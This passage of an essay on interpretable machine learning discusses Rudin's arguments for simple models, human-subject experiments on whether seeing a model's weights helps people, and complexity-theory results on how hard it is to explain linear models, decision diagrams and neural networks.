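Rudin recommends building models with such forms from the start. The useful form depends on the field, but it might have few inputs, or an output that can only rise as a certain input rises. One benefit is that people can combine the model with what they know from elsewhere. The COMPAS reoffending score takes no account of how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't realise this. If they could see the formula, they would know to consider the crime separately.

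A list of the inputs would be enough to reveal that omission. The formula helps more when the form asks about something the model ignores, as happens with 25 of the lender's questions, because a zero weight guarantees that the answer never affects the output.

Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, and if people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. According to Rudin, a list of three rules is as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

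Rudin's best example of reasoning with a simple model comes from work on New York's electricity grid, where a team had to predict failures from messy records, some more than a century old. On a fixed set of data, no algorithm was more than about 1% better than another. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls that the team could discuss a logistic regression with the power engineers, whose comments helped to correct the data and refine the problem, which improved accuracy. The short formula gave the engineers something to compare with their own knowledge, even though that knowledge, as the sceptic would point out, came from outside the model.

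Surrogate models provide a cleaner test of the sceptic's conclusion. Someone who fits a small decision tree to a black box's outputs knows nothing about the black box beyond the query results and the assumptions made in choosing a tree. If the tree helps people reason, the help must come from its form. Páez argues that a simple surrogate does help because, like a toy model in physics, it lets people draw inferences about the system it stands for. In his view, understanding a model means being able to use it and to say what would happen if the inputs were different. A tree shows how the inputs combine, whereas separate queries give only piecemeal correlations.

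Inferences from a surrogate are less secure than inferences from the lender's formula, because the surrogate may not match the model on every input. Many surrogates can also fit the same model about equally well. Páez accepts this, and asks only that a surrogate be reasonably accurate and that tests confirm that users understand it.

Páez also describes a method that Jung and others published in 2017 for making models simple enough to use without a computer. It selects a few inputs, fits a logistic regression and rounds the weights to small whole numbers. They applied it to 165,000 decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. A checklist that used only age and past failures to appear in court did about as well as a random forest with 64 inputs. A judge can work out the score mentally and see that nothing else about the defendant affects it.

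### Verbal and substantive disagreements

Much of the dispute between the sceptic and Räz is over what "more" means. The sceptic is right that the weights add no information about f. Räz can accept this, and the sceptic can accept that the weights let a person reach many more conclusions in a few minutes, as the list of facts about the lender's applicants shows.

The argument over fragile weights is also partly verbal, since nobody disputes that the sign changes in the flu example. Lipton counts the change against the interpretability of linear models. Räz replies that it affects what we can learn about the world with a model, but that we can still understand the model itself perfectly well. Rudin adds that some models are useful without any causal reading. For example, past crimes can help predict future ones without causing them.

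Breiman and Rudin disagree about whether accurate simple models usually exist. Breiman held that accuracy generally requires complexity. Rudin uses the Rashomon effect to argue against this view. When outcomes are noisy, complicated models gain little accuracy, and many different models do about equally well. If the set of good models is large enough, and simple functions can approximate complicated ones closely, then some of the good models will be simple.

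The argument is plausible for problems such as credit and reoffending, and has some early support. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, replied to Breiman in 2001 that an additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman thought this was an exception. Even the hepatitis data fit Rudin's view fairly well, since a random forest using variable 12 alone had an error rate of 14.3%, only 2 percentage points above the full forest's.

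But Rudin prefers additive models and carefully optimised trees to linear models. She thinks linear models are often too simple, because they force risk to change by the same amount with every year of age. Her argument doesn't extend to problems with little noise, such as recognising objects in photographs, where she agrees that complex neural networks are far ahead.

The replies to Wentworth also raise the substantive question of how large a model can become before its form stops helping. Five weights are clearly few enough and a trillion too many, but we can't find the limit between them by philosophical argument. The limit depends on what people can do with a formula in front of them and on how much computation it takes to answer questions about functions of different forms.

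## Are simple models easier to reason about, in tests and in theory?

The lender's five weights let a careful reader derive facts about every applicant at once. Researchers have tested whether people do better in practice when they can see a model's weights. Computer scientists have also studied how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model from its full description, which doesn't depend on human ability.

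### Guessing apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression that used either eight inputs or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two regressions gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

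The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 for each of the four presentations and another 250 with no model. After practising on ten apartments, participants with a model saw twelve new ones. They guessed what the model would predict for each, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw two weights were the best at guessing the model's output, and people who saw eight were the worst. Those who saw only ten worked examples did better than those who saw the examples and eight weights. Anyone who did the arithmetic with the eight weights would have been almost exactly right, so most of that group presumably estimated by eye.

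Seeing the weights didn't make people follow the model more closely either. For ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-input model and its weights strayed from its predictions about as far as people who used the eight-input black box. Both groups would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model's predictions.

The twelfth apartment, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both regressions add $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so their predicted prices for this apartment were far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't.

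A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, gave similar results. In the third, 1,000 participants priced every apartment unaided before they saw a model, and then revised their estimates. If u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the revised one and m the model's prediction, the weight of advice is

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

which is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its prediction. It was no higher with two visible weights than with the eight-input black box. This time, however, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's large errors.

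Perhaps they had already noticed the odd layouts while pricing the apartments unaided. The fourth experiment tested this by warning half of its 800 participants that certain apartments were unusual. People who saw the weights again corrected the errors less when they had no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned. This is good evidence that the weights had distracted people from the apartment.

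The weights did help the researchers, who used them to see how much the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and then designed the three-bathroom apartment. A formula makes this kind of reasoning about untested inputs easy, but the experiments didn't ask participants to do it. They are strong evidence that showing people a model's weights may not improve their decisions. Because they measured quick judgments by members of the public about one set of apartments, they are weak evidence about what an expert can work out with more time.

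### Later experiments

Fewer inputs helped people guess the output of a regression they could see, but may not help with every task. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) asked people to use explanations to tell which black-box model was more accurate, and found no evidence that the number of inputs in an explanation made a difference.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) studied whether people choose to use a model in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals, with a bonus for accuracy. They could get help from an additive model with six inputs, and about half of them saw a plot of each input's effect. In two of the three conditions, participants had to decide beforehand whether to rely on the model. Seeing the plots raised the share who relied on it slightly, but not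 significantly. Letting them adjust each of its predictions by up to 50 bicycles raised that share significantly.

Only 180 people made this choice, so the study could easily have missed a 10-point effect of the plots. Willingness to use a model is also a poor measure of understanding, because someone who understands a model may have good reason to reject it.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) measured understanding more directly. They trained neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six inputs, then described each network with surrogate models. Their 340 participants saw a decision tree, the weights of a logistic regression, or both, and had to predict the network's decision or change one input to reverse it.

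Whether weights or rules are easier to reason with depends on the function they describe. The weights helped most with wine, where the inputs had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most with mushrooms, where the effects weren't linear. People found the tree harder to use from memory than when they could see it, but this made no such difference with the weights. People were also worse at reversing decisions than at predicting them.

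How easy a simple model is to reason about also depends on the reader. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), participants who liked using regression weights to estimate values such as house prices tended to have technical backgrounds, while some others struggled to understand the weights.

### Three questions with exact answers

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models without using human readers. It measures how much computation it takes to answer three questions about a model, given the model's full description. All inputs and outputs are yes or no.

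- **Smallest change:** how few inputs can we change to reverse a decision?
- **Smallest sufficient set:** how few inputs can we hold fixed and still guarantee the decision, whatever the other inputs are?
- **Counting:** if we fix some inputs, how many combinations of the others lead to a yes?

The answers are the same for any two models with the same input-output map, but the work needed to extract them from each model's description differs.

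For a linear classifier, sorting is enough to answer the first two. The lender's formula is 1 + 3·x₁ + 2·x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − 4·x₅, and the lender approves scores of 4 or more. Take an applicant with the highest possible score, 7, and sort the answers by how many points the applicant would lose if each one changed:

| Current answer | Points lost if it changes |
|---|---|
| No past bankruptcy | 4 |
| Steady income | 3 |
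| Clean repayment record | 2 |
| Owns a home | 1 |
| No recent move | 1 |

We can find the smallest change by starting from the top. A bankruptcy alone lowers the score to 3, so one change is enough to reverse the decision.

To find the smallest sufficient set, we fix the answers one at a time, starting with those that could lower the score most, and assume the worst about the rest. With only the bankruptcy answer fixed, the score could fall to 7 − 3 − 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. If we also fix the income, it could fall to 3, and if we fix the repayment record too, it can't fall below 5. These three answers therefore guarantee approval. No two answers could, because fixing the top two prevents the largest possible loss and the score could still fall to 3.

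Sorting works because changing an answer shifts the score by the same number of points whatever else changes. In a neural network, two changes might do nothing separately but reverse the decision together. Ranking inputs by their separate effects then does not show which pair to try. Thirty inputs have 435 pairs and about 30 million sets of ten.

Barceló and colleagues prove that no method can quickly find the smallest change for every network, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. They show that a network can encode vertex cover, a problem known to be hard. On a road map, vertex cover means choosing the fewest junctions so that every road has at least one end at a chosen junction.

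Their results also cover decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. No path through the diagram contains the same question twice.

| Question | Linear classifiers | Decision diagrams | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient set | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
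| Counting | #P-complete | Fast | #P-complete |

"Fast" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is easy to check but may be hard to find. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, because even checking a proposed solution can be difficult. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, and computer scientists generally believe they are the hardest of the four.

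The table mostly supports the common view that linear models and trees are easier to interpret than networks. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) finds the same pattern when the task is to find the largest change to an input that leaves the decision unchanged. Barceló and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, finding the smallest change that alters the decision is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

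These results describe how hard the worst cases become as models grow. For a small network with thirty yes/no inputs, a computer can still answer every question in the table by running the network on all of the roughly one billion input combinations. Barceló and colleagues don't present their measure as a definition of interpretability, because most definitions refer to human understanding.

### Where the ranking breaks

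Linear classifiers lose their advantage when we need an exact count. Suppose we know only that an applicant to the lender has a steady income. Of the 16 combinations of the other four relevant answers, 7 lead to approval, but we can't find this number by sorting the weights.

If the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can still count quickly by adding one input at a time and recording how many combinations give each total. A thousand weights between −10 and 10 produce at most 10,001 different totals. But if the weights have hundreds of digits, almost every combination may have its own total, which would make the record about as long as the full input-output table.

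Approximate counts are easier to compute than exact ones. Barceló and colleagues show that a fast algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the true count for linear classifiers. Under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for networks. In practice, 10,000 random queries usually estimate the share of approvals to within one percentage point for either kind of model, so this difference matters mainly when the share is tiny.

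The questions on an applicant's path through a decision tree always form a sufficient set, but a smaller one may exist, and finding it is NP-complete even for a single tree.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, ask for the smallest set of inputs that determines every decision a model makes. This changes the ranking:

| Smallest sufficient set | For one decision | For all decisions |
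|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | Fast |
| Neural networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

A set of inputs that determines all decisions must contain every input that ever makes a difference, and it needs no others. We can therefore test the inputs one at a time instead of searching through sets, which makes the problem easier for diagrams and networks. For linear classifiers, the problem is harder than explaining one decision, because an input can have a nonzero weight and still never affect a decision. Suppose each input is 0 or 1, and a lender approves applicants when 4·x₁ + 4·x₂ + x₃ is at least 4. The first two terms add up to 0, 4 or 8, so x₃ never changes the decision.

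An input can change a decision only if some combination of the other weights falls just short of the threshold. When there are many weights with many digits each, checking this is as hard as the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total. A person can therefore read the weight of x₃ immediately but may not be able to tell whether x₃ ever changes a decision. The difficulty disappears if the model returns the score itself, because any input with a nonzero weight then affects the output.

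According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025), even finding the smallest change becomes hard when two linear classifiers are combined. Suppose one classifier says yes if a total is at least 1,000, and the other says yes if the same total is at most 1,000. Both say yes only when the total is exactly 1,000, so finding an input that satisfies both is again the subset-sum problem. By contrast, the smallest change can still be found quickly for any fixed number of decision trees, although the work grows quickly as trees are added. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations of leaves to check.

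The sorting shortcut also works for additive models when each input has only a few possible values. We calculate the most that each input could lower the score, then sort these losses as before. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that this works even if a neural network computes each input's effect. For continuous inputs, the method is still fast when the effects are smooth curves made of simple polynomials, but not when neural networks or boosted trees compute them.

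Interactions between inputs can remove this advantage. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the smallest sufficient set can be as hard for an additive model with interactions as for an unrestricted network, even if each interaction involves only a small, fixed number of inputs. The paper also gives faster methods for cases where the interactions overlap little or users accept a stricter test.

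The stricter test lets a shared input take different values in different terms. Suppose x₂ appears in two terms, which contribute −2 and 3 when x₂ = 0, and 3 and −2 when x₂ = 1. The real total is always 1, but the stricter test allows −2 from both terms, giving a total of −4, which no input produces. Any set that passes is therefore sufficient, but the test can also reject some sufficient sets. In tests on nine benchmarks, the resulting explanations were still much smaller than those from standard methods.

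### Accepting a high probability

A guarantee that covers every input can require a very large explanation. Suppose a model has 1,000 yes/no inputs, with a weight of 1,000 on the first and 1 on each of the others, and says yes when the total weight of the yes inputs is at least 1,250. If every input is yes, we must fix 251 of them to guarantee the decision, the first and any 250 others. But if we fix only the first and choose the rest by coin flip, about 500 of them will be yes, and the total will almost certainly reach 1,250. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) notes that a set giving 99.9999% certainty can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest set that gives a full guarantee.

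Probability complicates the search, however, because fixing another input can make a decision less certain. The lender's original model, 2·x₁ + 4·x₁·x₂, approves only applicants with both a steady income and a clean record. If both are coin flips, a random applicant has a 75% chance of rejection. For a rejected applicant with a clean record but no steady income, fixing the record as clean lowers the chance of rejection to 50%.

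*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that this can't happen when we average over all applicants. In the lender's case, fixing the record raises the average chance of getting the same decision from 62.5% to 75%. We can therefore start with all the inputs and remove them one at a time until removing any of the remaining ones would take the average below a chosen level. No smaller set contained in the final one will reach that level, though a smaller set that includes other inputs might.

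If the input distribution is a finite dataset, this method is fast for any model that is fast to run, including a neural network. It needs only the model's output on each row, so it is as easy to use with black-box access as with the weights. The corresponding problem for a single decision is NP-hard for neural networks and forests of trees. So whether a model's form makes a question easier depends on whether the question is about one decision or many, and about all possible inputs or only those in a dataset.

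### What simplicity costs in accuracy

Simple models can still predict well on many tabular datasets. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, observe that many standard algorithms perform similarly on a vast number of datasets. They connect this to the Rashomon effect and prove that, under certain assumptions, some of the well-performing models must be simple.

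*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a practical test based on this work, which is to train several kinds of model, such as boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression, and compare their performance. If they perform about equally well, a simpler model with similar accuracy may well exist. The test is easy to run and worth doing before choosing a black box, but it relies on a correlation, and someone still has to find the simple model.

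In the apartment study, the regression on bathrooms and floor area was almost as accurate as the one with eight inputs, and both explained 82% of the variation in prices. Both are simple models, so this doesn't show how accurate a more complicated model could have been.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found that a black box ranked cases better than an additive model made of smooth curves. The probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one was 0.917 for the black box and 0.900 for the additive model, a difference of 17 pairs in every thousand. That difference may be acceptable for a model people can check, but it could matter in a medical test that thousands of people take.

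The paper argues for keeping the black box and explaining it, because predictors built from the explanations were nearly as accurate as the black box. This is fair if accuracy is the main concern, though these predictors may not use the same inputs as the black box.

Simple models can lose more accuracy when inputs interact. Across Refaeli and colleagues' nine benchmarks, networks with interactions were much more accurate than purely additive ones. Adding a few important interactions may recover most of the lost accuracy, but they prove that even small interactions can make exact explanations hard to compute.

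For general language tasks, such as answering questions or writing an essay, nobody knows of a simple model that comes close to the accuracy of large neural networks. A weighted sum of words can filter spam reasonably well, but it can't represent the way "not" changes the meaning of "bad". A table that predicts each token from the previous two is simple in form, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it would need up to 10¹⁵ entries, and its predictions still couldn't depend on any earlier tokens.

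Language is also a good test of Rudin's argument that noisy outcomes leave room for simple models. The next word in a text is often very uncertain, yet large networks predict it far better than any known short formula. Noise is therefore not enough. Rudin's other condition is that a close simple approximation exists, and nobody has found one for language.
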